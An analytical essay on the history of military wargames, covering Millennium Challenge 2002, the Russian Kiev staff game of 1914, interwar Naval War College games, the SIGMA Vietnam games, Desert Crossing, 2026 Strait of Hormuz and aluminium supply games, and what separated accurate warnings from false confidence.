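In Millennium Challenge 2002, a wargame set in a Gulf state in 2007, retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper played the commander of Red's forces. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), his secret report that the Pentagon declassified in 2024, quotes the experiment's analysis plan, which defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept but did not include rejecting it. At first, though, Red seemed to be a real opponent. Van Riper could not see Blue's positions, because filters removed them from his screens, and he hid his plans even from the ambassador who played Red's head of government. Computer models calculated the results of each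 engagement, which an exercise control group could accept or change.

Blue sent Red eight demands with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper tried twice to open talks and got no response. The United States had publicly adopted a policy of pre-emption that summer, and more of its ships were entering the Gulf, so he concluded that war was coming anyway and struck first. Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* (2026) describes an attack with cruise missiles launched from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying, radio-silent aircraft, and with speedboats full of explosives. The attack was over in about ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

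Blue had some warning of the attack. A day earlier, Red had rehearsed it over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft, and Blue did not react. Blue had also noted in an intelligence summary that Red's training was consistent with a simultaneous missile strike on a major American ship.

Later accounts disagree about how many ships Blue lost. Just Security gives sixteen, while *The Art of War(games)* (Breeze, 2025) gives nineteen, including an aircraft carrier. The control group ruled that Blue had lost four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the group had worked backwards from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

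Red was restricted even before the strike. The scenario skipped about two weeks while Blue's forces deployed, so Red could not mine the approaches or fire on arriving ships. Red also could not start any significant attack at night, because there were too few staff to run the game around the clock. The control group revised this rule twice in two days, and one version for land forces read "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may."

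On 29 July the exercise director began bypassing Van Riper and sending orders to Red's units through his chief of staff. Live landings were scheduled, and Blue had not yet cleared the way for them. The control group told Red to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and strike them, and planned to turn off any that survived. The director also refused Van Riper's request to use nerve gas against an invasion, saying it did not fit the character Van Riper was playing. On 5 August Blue's staff found they could not muster enough force to take four defended islands, so the control group had Red script a surrender on two of them. Blue also could not find Red's general. From 5 August the organisers scripted his location each day, until a Blue raid killed him on 9 August as planned. Van Riper eventually gave up his command.

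Thousands of troops, with their ships and aircraft, were following a fixed timetable, and losing the fleet would have wrecked most of it in the first week. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer of Joint Forces Command said the organisers had constrained Van Riper in places "in order to facilitate the conduct of the experiment" and left him free in others. Hanson, a critic of the exercise, accepts that umpires may change an outcome to serve another legitimate objective, as long as they record what they changed and why.

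They also disputed Red's methods. Hanson reports their claim that Van Riper had exceeded his mandate, and Breeze says that the adjudicator ruled the attack "wouldn't have happened". The objection has some merit. A fault in the simulation prevented Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface warfare later recounted without the hits from those missiles, and only one more ship survived, the cruiser *Antietam*. Van Riper complained about the jump in the calendar, but it too helped him, because it put the first of Blue's ships in the Gulf before play began.

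Van Riper answered that Red had to document every capability it wanted, while Blue used weapons that did not yet exist. Blue's ships fired 117 interceptors against ballistic missiles, but the Navy would have owned only 50 even if its first batch had arrived a year early.

The strike suggests that the concept had a serious weakness against an enemy who attacks first, though the simulation was too rough to show that a real fleet would have sunk in ten minutes. Correcting the software fault barely changed the result, but the control group overruled it. The needs of the live exercise justified refloating the ships, but they don't justify counting what happened after 29 July as evidence for the concept, because by then the exercise director was setting the main conditions of battle for Red.

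Joint Forces Command still treated the exercise as a valid test. Its final report calls the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", and a spokesman, Captain John Carman, said it had validated the major concepts. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the air component commander, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, credits stealth aircraft with managing to "kick down the door" of Red's air defences. But some of those defences had their radars on because the control group had ordered it, so the outcome doesn't show how much the aircraft achieved on their own. The final report did keep part of the lesson in a passage deep inside it, quoted by Just Security, that tells commanders to prepare for a pre-emptive attack by an enemy with no diplomatic way out. The report's executive summary, though, blames Van Riper's tactics on "a renegade element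 within the red leadership".

Critics often connect the exercise with the invasion of Iraq seven months later. During the invasion, Lieutenant General William Wallace, who commanded the US Army's V Corps, said, "This wasn't the enemy we wargamed against", though Hanson warns that people took the remark out of context. Breeze argues that a rigged game led to poor policy, but does not identify a decision in the invasion plan that depended on it. There is good evidence that the exercise gave the command unearned confidence in its concepts, but much less evidence that this confidence affected the war.

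### The Russian staff game of April 1914

Breeze also retells the usual story of the game that senior Russian generals played in Kiev in the spring of 1914. In this version they rehearsed an invasion of East Prussia by two armies, one passing north of the Masurian Lakes and the other south. The German team held the northern army with a small force, moved the rest of its troops south and destroyed the southern army. In August the same two generals, Rennenkampf and Samsonov, carried out the same plan, and the Germans destroyed Samsonov's army at Tannenberg in the same way.

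*Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, by James Halstead, describes a very different Kiev game, which opened with a German attack on Russia and ended just as the Russian armies began to invade East Prussia. Halstead draws on recent research by Oleg Alpeev, who used a wider range of sources than earlier writers. Breeze cites a 1968 popular history that takes the episode entirely from one Russian account. Aleksei Polivanov's *К истории Великой Войны* ("On the History of the Great War", 1920) records that Samsonov wasn't in Kiev.

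The Russian General Staff held the game to promote a plan it had already finished. Evgenii Sergeev's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014) describes the 1912 plan as a compromise between generals who wanted to concentrate on Austria-Hungary and those who wanted to strike East Prussia. If Germany turned most of its army against France, four Russian armies would fight the Austrians and two would face the Germans. Many commanders disliked the plan. The General Staff removed one of them, Nikolai Klyuev, from his post as chief of staff in Warsaw, but it could not remove them all. It therefore brought the senior generals together from 20 to 24 April by the old Russian calendar (3 to 7 May in the West) to convince them the plan was correct and give them practice in command. The game's directors shared that aim. Neither Halstead nor Polivanov names the officer who played the Germans.

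Play started on the tenth day after mobilisation, with five German corps in East Prussia. The Germans attacked Russia's First Army, which had not had time to mobilise its reserve divisions, and the Second Army was too far away to help. The First Army counterattacked and came close to defeat. Then the British army arrived in France, and three of the five German corps left East Prussia to meet it. The Russians drove the Germans back only after those corps had left. Against Austria-Hungary, the plan worked as promised.

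Halstead calls the departure of the three corps an "extremely heavy thumb" on the scale. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online recounts that in August the German high command did the reverse and sent two corps from France to East Prussia, but they arrived after the battle.

The game did expose a coordination problem, since one army nearly collapsed while the other was out of reach, but the directors drew few wider lessons from it. The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, concluded that the game had made it possible to verify the "correctness of the general considerations" behind the deployment, and that only details needed adjusting. *Documents of strategic war games of the Russian General Staff 1906–1914* (Alpeev, 2023) argues that such records help to explain the failure in East Prussia and reveal the General Staff's errors.

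The game mostly assumed that supply would not be a problem. Polivanov writes that it did not cover the complicated work of organising the rear of the armies. Some participants still pointed out that Russia was short of artillery shells and that its armies lacked medical equipment, but nobody acted on these remarks. Polivanov is not a neutral witness, since he replaced Sukhomlinov as war minister in 1915 and had pressed for a similar game in 1910, which the Tsar's court called off on the day it was due to begin. But his criticism about supply is specific, and the events of the campaign support it.

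Russia invaded East Prussia fifteen days after mobilisation to honour its treaty with France, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Warfare 1914-1918 (Russian Empire)*. The First Army went north of the lakes and the Second Army south. By 25 August the Second Army had marched for eight days without a halt. Its chief of staff reported that field bakeries had arrived late, that the army's transport was 40 per cent short of wagons, and that some units had eaten up to two-thirds of their reserve of hard biscuit. When the First Army stopped advancing, the Germans left a cavalry screen in front of it, moved most of their troops south by rail and surrounded the Second Army. Polivanov puts its losses at 165,000 killed and captured. Breeze gives over 120,000.

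The Kiev game misled the staff about East Prussia more than it warned them. The directors did not need to overrule the result, because the departure of the three corps had already saved the plan. The staff ignored real warnings about shells and medical equipment, but those warnings concerned the whole army and did not predict Tannenberg.

A German staff game of 1905 had come much closer to predicting it, and the Russians had the record before the war. In the passage Polivanov quotes, almost every German officer who had played the Russian side sent one army north of the lakes and the other around them to the south, confident of crushing the Germans in between. Each time the Germans slipped away and attacked the southern army's left flank, where it was most vulnerable. On 27 August 1914 Klyuev, who now commanded a corps in Russia's southern army, telegraphed that the Germans were carrying out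 their war games and that he would bear this in mind the next day. Polivanov did not know whether anyone showed Samsonov the message. Samsonov did not order a retreat that day, when it might still have saved most of his army.

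## Wargames that gave accurate warnings

The German staff game of 1905 has a reputation for foresight, and so do several American games: the Naval War College's games of a war with Japan, the SIGMA games on Vietnam, the Desert Crossing seminar on Iraq, and a long run of games about Iran. In each case, someone who took part said afterwards that they had seen the trouble coming. Such statements need to be checked against documents written before the event, because a player who has sat through a dozen imagined disasters will remember the one that came true.

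### The Naval War College and the war with Japan

Between 1919 and 1941, students at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, spent most of their year playing wargames. *The Blue Sword* (Vlahos, 1980) counts 304 game days out of 326 for the class of 1932, and 318 surviving game records for the whole period. Of 136 strategic games, 127 were against Japan, which the college called Orange. The 106 tactical games were more evenly divided, with 52 against Britain, whose fleet was the toughest opponent to practise on.

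A strategic game began with two staffs, separated by screens, drawing their fleets' tracks on gridded tracing paper. Umpires combined the tracks on a master plot that neither side could see. When the fleets met, play could move to a tiled floor, where players manoeuvred lead model ships in moves that each stood for three minutes. The refereeing was extremely rigid, and working out the effect of battleship gunfire for a single move took 45 calculations. The rulebook grew to 160 pages, a quarter of them about aircraft, more than any other subject.

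In most of the strategic games, Blue's fleet had to cross the Pacific, free the Philippines, which were then American, and beat the Japanese navy. For years the scenarios sent it straight there. Blue finished a 1923 game with 15 capital ships active in the southern Philippines, and a 1928 game with ten battleships afloat. In 1933 only seven came through undamaged. These counts measure slightly different things, but judging by any of them, the fleet did not arrive ready for a decisive battle.

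Captain Wilbur Van Auken of the Naval War College's research department wrote an unusually full record of the 1933 game, *Operations Problem IV-1933* (1933), that December. Rear Admiral Ernest King, who later commanded the US Navy in the Second World War, played Blue's commander, and Rear Admiral C. R. Train played Japan's. The staff didn't use King's own plan because it would not have made an interesting game, so King agreed to play another, which took the fleet south of the Japanese-held islands. In earlier games, slow supply ships had held the fleet to 11 knots or less and exposed it to submarines. To test a remedy, the staff assumed supply ships that could make 14 knots.

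King turned south on the second day, and Train lost track of him for a week. After Japanese submarines found him again, Train sent cruisers and destroyers against his fleet on two nights. Blue lost the carrier *Ranger* and more than 30 destroyers, and had three battleships sunk or crippled and 12 heavy cruisers sunk or badly damaged. Japan lost 14 cruisers and nearly three-quarters of its destroyers. Both commanders still thought they had the stronger fleet, but Blue's was over 3,200 miles from Pearl Harbor, and its ships with underwater damage would probably not have made it home. Blue's losses were about the same as in the slower games.

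The route and the players had changed along with the speed, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of speed. Van Auken wrote that Train might well have missed the fleet altogether if the game had not assumed reliable communication with forces 4,000 miles away, and that no rules could cover everything that might happen in a night battle. Other assumptions favored Blue. The real navy could not have gathered at Hawaii fully manned and trained, and Van Auken doubted that more than half of it would be free for such an expedition. He expected Manila to hold out for no more than two weeks, and thought the public would not support a war with such poor odds.

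Naval historian Norman Friedman writes in a Hoover Institution essay that the college's comments on this game led the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the Pacific plan into the one the navy carried out from 1943 to 1945. Later games followed the slower approach. According to Vlahos, by 1935 Blue was advancing through the Japanese-held islands in stages and building a base at Truk on the way, and a 1939 game opened in the third year of the war.

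Soon after this success, the navy moved the college out of the Chief's office and into the education system, and stopped consulting it on matters such as warship design. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that the navy had already made most of the important decisions by then. Another Hoover Institution essay gives the games less direct credit. It describes a traditional navy that often dismissed them, and attributes their influence to the officers who had played them as students and later ran the war.

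The best-known praise for the games comes from Chester Nimitz's *An Address to Naval War College* (1960). Nimitz, who studied there in 1922–23 and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, told the students that so many people had played out the war beforehand in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". Sea History (2020), which quotes the line, adds that he was playing to his audience.

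Taken literally, the remark is false. The Strategy Bridge's *Fire One, Fire Ten* recounts that within five hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered its submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships, a mission the crews had not expected and that had never been part of navy doctrine. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Recapturing the Interwar Navy's Strategic Magic*, which is very favorable to the games, lists submarine warfare, carrier task forces and the atomic bomb as major departures from the plan the games produced. The major battleship engagement rehearsed so often at Newport never happened. The attack on Pearl Harbor is harder to classify. According to a U.S. Navy history, carriers had achieved surprise there in several exercises at sea between the wars, so the idea was familiar, but the 1933 game began with Blue's whole fleet safely assembled in Hawaii.

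The number of games weakens Nimitz's remark further, because after 127 strategic games against Japan, almost any course the war took would have resembled one of them. A planner in 1941 needed to know which games to believe. The 1933 analysis is much better evidence because it makes a definite claim, that a fleet sent straight across would arrive crippled, and gives the losses behind it. But nobody can check that claim against the war, since the navy never tried the dash. Warnings that people act on are generally hard to check for this reason.

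Nimitz had made a more modest claim nineteen years earlier. Speaking at the college on 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor, he said it had "strengthened and regularized" its graduates' reasoning. Jon Scott Logel of the college's wargaming department quotes the speech in a third Hoover Institution essay, and concludes that the games succeeded as practice in judgement, not as prediction. Lillard (2013), in *Playing War*, similarly attributes their effect to persistence and to the shared experience they gave the officer corps. That seems right for the series as a whole. The 1933 game is the main exception, because its results bore on one particular decision.

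### SIGMA and the bombing of North Vietnam

The Pentagon's joint staff ran the SIGMA games on South-East Asia from 1962 to 1967. Their players were far more senior than Newport's and included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. According to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members May 19, 1964* (1964), the first game of 1964 was played between 6 and 9 April to test American strategies for an escalating war in Vietnam. Three teams of about fifteen people played two freely refereed moves.

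*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the findings hardly changed from game to game, although the scenarios, rules and players did. After the 1962 game, the Red team explained that it had meant to win "even though it might take years", whereas Blue seemed to be trying not to lose. The lesson drawn at the time was that American troops, once sent, "will be there for some time". In the later games, Blue repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. The final report of SIGMA I-64 added that the strategy would need strong backing from Congress and the public.

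The war followed this pattern closely. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) describes a second game in late summer 1964, a few months before sustained bombing began. Marines landed at Da Nang in March 1965. American combat troops stayed until 1973, and North Vietnam won two years later.

Unlike Nimitz's remark, these warnings were written down before the event, and at least one reader used them in time. In 1964 George Ball, the under-secretary of state, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam after "a recently played war game that demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". John McCone, the director of the CIA, also recorded that the games had lowered his confidence in bombing.

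"Demonstrated" was too strong a word, however, because bombing fails in a freely refereed game if the control team thinks it would fail. The director of a 1964 game wrote that North Vietnam could probably "absorb any quantity of punishment" and keep up the pressure on the South, but this referred to the air and commando raids that South Vietnam could then carry out, a small fraction of what the US Air Force could do. Critics said the games did not give "sufficient weight to airpower", and the design offered no way to prove them wrong. Experienced people had judged, correctly, that the North would endure, and the game made senior officials face that judgement for several days.

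Most of those officials did not change their minds. LeMay, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, all attacked the games as biased or useless. McNamara complained that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found that officials cited the results in discussions at the State Department and the National Security Council, but have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. Johnson may still have heard of them, but the people who passed advice to him included some of the games' strongest critics, and Ball was arguing against them from a junior position.

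Some of the praise for SIGMA goes too far. The Hoover Institution, which holds the archive, says the games accurately predicted the dates of the start of the bombing and the Marine landing at Da Nang. In a wargame, the control team often picks dates because it has to schedule the next move, so a match on dates is weaker evidence of foresight than the finding about bombing. Schneider and Ganz also credit the games with showing that the United States could not control how the war escalated. The fighting spread into Laos and Cambodia, but it never became an open war with China or the Soviet Union.

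### Desert Crossing and Iraq after Saddam Hussein

In the late 1990s General Anthony Zinni led US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East. He later said he had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none for rebuilding Iraq afterwards. His command therefore held a wargame called Desert Crossing with more than seventy people from the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Council and the CIA. The Hoover Institution archive dates it to 28–30 June 1999. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006), which introduces the declassified papers, dates it to late April, but the April paper in that collection comes from an intelligence conference held to prepare for the game.

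Desert Crossing was closer to a tabletop exercise than a wargame, though it is usually called a wargame. Central Command presented a draft plan, and the participants discussed its phases, risks and what each agency would have to do. They considered a "worst case" and a "most likely" version of Iraq after Saddam. There is no mention in the archive's description of a team that played an Iraqi faction and tried to win.

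The after-action report, as Strother quotes it, warned that removing Saddam could bring "rival forces bidding for power" and split Iraqi society along religious or ethnic lines. Some groups at the seminar expected a transitional government to face widespread bloodshed as factions tried to eliminate their enemies. Restoring order and securing the borders might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or subservient to outsiders. *Cobra II*, in a passage reproduced by 911plus, adds that the seminar found the United States knew too little about the Iraqis who might replace Saddam. After the 2003 invasion, Iraq went through an insurgency and then a sectarian civil war, and its government struggled for years to look independent of Washington.

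Other parts of the report hold up less well. It records a consensus that the United States would not intervene without coalition support, except in dire circumstances such as the use of weapons of mass destruction or a humanitarian catastrophe. In 2003 the United States invaded with Britain and a few smaller contingents, though neither emergency had occurred. Whether that counts as a miss depends on what the participants meant by coalition support, but they plainly didn't expect a war on those terms. The report also called a democratic government "not feasible", which was too categorical given that Iraq has held contested national elections since 2005, though its politics have often been violent. The participants wanted Middle Eastern governments to lead in forming a transitional government, with American help, but Washington set up its own occupation authority, so the proposal was never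 tested.

In 2004 Zinni said that the first meeting had "surfaced all the problems that have exactly happened now". The report is good, but he overstated its accuracy, and seventy experts asked what might go wrong will name many problems, some of which will happen. A speech Zinni gave in October 2002, five months before the invasion, is better evidence of his foresight. In it he said, "God help us if we think this transition will occur easily."

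People have drawn opposite lessons from Desert Crossing about troop numbers. Zinni's plan called for 400,000 troops, about 240,000 more than Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved, and Zinni thought they were needed to secure the towns quickly. But Thomas Blanton, whose archive obtained the papers, said the game suggested a failed state even with 400,000, according to CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*. The seminar can't settle how much troop numbers mattered, because that would have required working through the occupation at least twice, with a large force and a small one.

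It is also unclear how the warning was lost. Zinni recalled telephoning Central Command before the invasion to tell the staff to "dust off Desert Crossing", and hearing that nobody knew what it was, which would mean the headquarters had forgotten the work within four years. He also recalled asking civilian agencies in 1999 to take on parts of a reconstruction plan and finding them uninterested. Victor Renuart, an Air Force general, said instead that planners had considered the conclusions and rejected them because they called for too many armoured divisions. Both accounts rely on memory, and a 2002 planning paper that mentioned the report would be stronger evidence than either.

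### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Within days Iranian forces were threatening tankers with boats, missiles and drones, and commercial traffic stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes former officials who had played through such a war, some of them in Pentagon games with dozens of participants. They say the players repeatedly concluded that Iran would answer a major American attack by closing the strait. Dennis Ross, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, said that "every single time, the first thing we focused on was the strait".

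Ross and the others spoke after the strait had closed. Their accounts agree with each other. *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, also states that American planning for a war with Iran always included a closure, so the subject very likely came up. But the game reports, unlike memories, could show how probable the players thought a closure was, how they expected Iran to do it, and how many other disasters they predicted.

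Some evidence dates from before the war. In June 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said on television that closing the strait would be "economic suicide" for Iran and that Washington had options for dealing with it. The same month, senators asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who was about to take over Central Command, about the threat. He discussed mines and minesweepers but not drones, and indicated that the military could deal with a closure in "weeks and months". In mid-February 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guard held a live-fire exercise called "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz". The after-action report on Millennium Challenge 2002, which the National Security Archive publicised in November 2024, also predates the war, but it concerns low-cost attacks on a fleet, not on merchant shipping.

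Rubio's and Cooper's statements show that senior officials had considered a closure before the war and thought it unlikely or manageable. The evidence for other expectations is only second-hand. According to the newspaper, President Trump may have thought Iran's government would fall before it could act, and he and his top officials appeared to believe that allies would help reopen the strait. The White House denies that it was unprepared. It says Trump knew Iran would try to stop shipping, and that he had many of Iran's mines and more than 40 minelaying vessels destroyed.

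The planners had expected a different sort of closure. Most analysts thought Iran would lay dozens or hundreds of mines, which would also have stopped its own tankers. On that assumption, Rubio's remark about economic suicide was reasonable. According to Ewers and Tabatabai, the prevailing view was that Iran would close the strait only as a last resort, although they had warned in 2020 that it was reducing its dependence on the route. Iran instead relied mainly on missiles and drones, which it could aim at selected ships. It charged certain ships a toll in Chinese currency and kept exporting its own oil for weeks, until the United States blockaded its shipping in April. Misjudging how Iran would close the strait therefore led people to misjudge how likely it was to do so. A game in which Red closed the strait with mines would have warned of the right event but still encouraged the belief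 that Iran wouldn't do it.

The planners also misjudged other parts of the war. Ewers and Tabatabai say experts expected more from Iran's allied militias and thought Iran would spare Gulf states it saw as uninvolved, such as Oman. Iran instead fired on all six Gulf monarchies on the first day. The experts correctly predicted that the regime would survive the loss of its leaders, which was perhaps the more important forecast, given what the White House reportedly hoped for.

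The games' central prediction, that Iran would close the strait if America attacked, holds only under certain conditions. Iran left the strait open after American aircraft bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025, but closed it the next spring after another American attack. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst who has run or played in several such games, attributes the difference to the aim of the 2026 attack, which was to bring down the government. Ross drew a similar lesson from 2011, when Iran backed down from a threat to the strait after a private warning from President Obama. He concluded that Iran's leaders would not risk their own survival over the strait. The 2026 attack already threatened their survival, so that restraint no longer applied.

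The people who planned for oil shortages had mostly worked apart from the military players, and some of them had not considered a full closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* reports that in 2022 a task force led by representatives of International Energy Agency member countries studied how best to use strategic oil reserves in a crisis. Landon Derentz, who took part for the US Energy Department, said the task force did not consider a full closure because one had never happened and because the response would have required diplomacy well beyond what the agency could coordinate. The agency says it has long included a closure in its emergency planning, including in 2019, and Derentz agrees that the task force was a separate exercise with a narrower purpose.

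An American exercise in 2007 had made the same choice. Sam Ori, who worked on it for the non-profit group SAFE, said that the idea of a full closure "was laughed out of the room" as alarmist. The exercise instead used a smaller disruption, which pushed oil to $165 a barrel after a year. In the real closure, oil stood at around $100 after two months and then rose to $126. The organisers had underestimated how severely the strait could be disrupted and may have overestimated how much a given loss of oil would raise the price, although the two periods differ in length and the American economy now depends less on oil.

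### The aluminium game

In July 2025, seven months before the attack on Iran, the Pentagon held a two-day game about the American supply of aluminium. *Pentagon war game exposed a critical U.S. aluminum risk months before Iran attacks* (Li, 2026) describes the game, drawing on a report by the Institute for Defense Analyses, the non-profit that ran it. About 80 officials and industry executives had to expand the country's aluminium capacity before and after a large war that would cut imports in 2027. A second disruption, such as a cyberattack that disabled a smelter, would happen at the same time. Players chose from cards that listed possible measures and their estimated costs, with budgets ranging from $1 billion to $12 billion, and placed their choices on a timeline.

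The players identified high-purity aluminium, which is used in fighter jets and armoured vehicles, as the weak point. The only large American producer had closed in 2022, and the report identified the United Arab Emirates as a crucial supplier. People with direct knowledge of the trade put the country's share of American imports at about 90 per cent. The players recommended a domestic stockpile, more production at home and cheaper electricity for smelters.

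In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged large aluminium plants in the Emirates and Bahrain, and the price of the metal rose to a four-year high. The closure of the strait made it harder to ship what the Gulf still produced. By August the damaged plant in the Emirates was running again but was still months from full capacity.

Former officials described the Hormuz games from memory, whereas this finding comes from a report on a game played before the war. The press described it only afterwards. The finding is also narrow. The players, who were preparing for an unspecified war in 2027, identified a dependence that would have mattered in any conflict that reached the Gulf. Li's account doesn't suggest that they foresaw Iranian drones over the Emirates. Analysts could have found the dependence in trade figures without a game, and the Commerce Department had already named the Kentucky smelter that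 closed in 2022 as the only American plant able to meet military demand for the metal. The game added priced remedies that officials and executives had argued over together.

Few of those remedies were in place when the war came. In 2025 the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, had asked for bids to provide high-purity aluminium from an American supplier, but it later withdrew the request without explanation. Tariffs meant to revive American smelting had raised prices so much that manufacturers bought only what they needed and did not stockpile. By August supplies were tight, but there was no shortage. Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who once advised the Pentagon on industrial policy, said that the government could get the metal if it paid more, though it might face delays.

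## What separated the warnings from the false confidence

The players in the aluminium game found a real weakness, and the government did little about it. Whether a game was right and whether anyone acted on it are separate questions. Popular histories of wargaming tend to treat them as one, perhaps because a commander who ignores a true warning makes a better story than a game that was wrong.

### Right or wrong, heeded or ignored

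Wargames have been right or wrong, and heeded or ignored, in every combination. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, describes a German game before 1914 that seems to have been right and was heeded. The younger Moltke, then chief of the general staff, insisted that the games take account of supplies. The game indicated that the two armies on the outer edge of the planned sweep through Belgium would run out of ammunition two days before the campaign ended, so he had the army form two motorised ammunition battalions. The 1933 game at Newport was probably also right and heeded, though the navy never tried the dash that failed in the game.

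SIGMA's finding about bombing was right, but most of the senior officials who heard it rejected it. The German army's games before its 1918 offensives may be a similar case. The historian Hans Delbrück wrote during the war that the games had roughly predicted the indecisive result and that the General Staff attacked anyway.

Most official wargames held before the 1991 war with Iraq predicted about 30,000 coalition casualties, including 6,000 American dead. According to Caffrey, the casualty predictions were more than 20 times too high. Commanders believed them and fitted out transport aircraft to evacuate the wounded when they needed those aircraft to carry fuel. The simulated Iraqis fought to the last man, so the coalition prepared for few prisoners. The Kiev game of 1914 and the later days of Millennium Challenge also produced wrong results that their sponsors accepted.

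Wrong answers that someone rejected get the least attention because nothing follows from them. The nine bomb hits in the Midway games are an example. Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department when he wrote *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), calls the Japanese umpires "perfectly justified" in overruling the dice, which had given level-flying bombers a highly improbable success. But he faults the staff for ignoring the question about an American carrier force on the flank. He says the question should at least have led them to search that sector more thoroughly.

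If someone did ask that question, the same game produced a wrong result that Ugaki rightly threw out and a correct worry that the staff wrongly ignored. It therefore makes more sense to judge each finding separately than to judge a game as a whole. The German staff's game of its attack on the Soviet Union, for example, produced an excellent estimate of Soviet losses but also the disastrous conclusion that the Soviets could not recover. In the game, the Germans had destroyed 240 Soviet divisions by early November 1941, and 60 remained. Caffrey reports that by the same date in the real war, the Germans had advanced about as far as predicted and destroyed 248 divisions, but they faced another 220 because the Soviets had raised new ones after the invasion.

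Caffrey's history is not always reliable. He repeats the popular version of the 1914 Russian game, which Alpeev's research contradicts, and he names Ugaki as commander of the carriers at Midway, when Ugaki was Yamamoto's chief of staff. His figures for 1941 and 1991 are specific enough to check, but the stories for which he is the only source are less certain.

### Six explanations and their counter-examples

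**A Red side free to win.** Downes-Martin and colleagues insist that Blue must be able to lose. They also advise sponsors to play Red, and never to play Blue or referee. Kaiser Wilhelm II's games are an example of what they warn against. In 1905, when the German staff played Schlieffen's plan for invading France, nearly everyone joined the Kaiser's side, which left two first lieutenants to play France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands. In the game, the French army collapsed before British help could arrive.

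Yet a British game that year ended the same way, though nobody in it had any reason to please the Kaiser. The British then reworked their mobilisation and cross-Channel plans, and in 1914 their army reached France in time to affect the fighting. The German game reached the same result as a serious one despite the Kaiser's feeble Red team, but it lacked a Red player with enough standing to ask how Britain would respond.

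A free Red team can also misjudge how the enemy will fight. Late in the Pacific war, US Marine games forecast casualties and the length of island battles so accurately that one marine called it "eerie". The next forecast was badly wrong because Red had followed Japan's earlier doctrine, while Japan had switched to making battles as long and deadly as possible for the Americans. Desert Crossing and the aluminium game had no Red team trying to win, yet both found real problems. A free Red team seems essential to support a claim that a plan will beat an opponent, but much less important when players are looking for gaps in their own side's preparations.

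**One difference was whether the referee was independent of the plan's owner.** The US Army tested new tank destroyers in large exercises before the country entered the Second World War. The head of the tank-destroyer programme supplied the guide that umpires used to judge how well the weapons worked. The guide overrated them, the exercises seemed to confirm that rating, and commanders used them too aggressively in early battles.

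An independent referee protects a game from wishful rulings but still gets bad results from a bad rulebook. Nobody needed a motive to get the 1991 casualty forecasts wrong, because the software had units fight on when real ones would have given up. In 1877 a Saxon captain had already published rules for when units give up. Independence is also not always necessary for an accurate ruling. Ugaki was refereeing his own commander's plan, and his ruling was closer to the truth than the result of the umpire's dice.

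**Rubel's main remedy is a sponsor with no stake in the answer.** He calls findings "whispers" when they are easy to dismiss because they are subtle or unwelcome, and he thinks a sponsor with a deadline or a doctrine to defend is unlikely to hear them. Contractors want the next contract, so they have a reason not to press such findings. Rubel would rather have war colleges run the games, with staff whom nobody can fire for an uncomfortable result, and have the head of the sponsoring organisation hear the findings directly. Downes-Martin and colleagues cite research on scientific fraud, which found that nearly all the perpetrators thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. All these conditions are common in wargaming, though the group adds that they don't prove deceit.

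The cases support only part of this. The SIGMA games came from an office that the Pentagon had set up in 1961 to give the joint staff an unbiased place to play. The games correctly predicted how the bombing would turn out, but this made little difference. Moltke had a very large stake in his plan and still found its ammunition problem. The Japanese navy gamed its own attack on Pearl Harbor, saw the American players find its carriers well out at sea, and changed the plan. Moltke and the navy both had time to make changes, and neither had to give up the operation. By the time of the Midway games the attack was a month away, and in Kiev the General Staff had already finished its plan. A sponsor who can still fix the plan without giving up the operation may listen better than one who doesn't care about the answer, though this rests on very few cases.

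Downes-Martin and colleagues seem aware of the difficulty. They advise designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions so that the sponsor will accept the result. They also advise against letting those preconceptions drive the design or the analysis, but it is hard to follow both pieces of advice.

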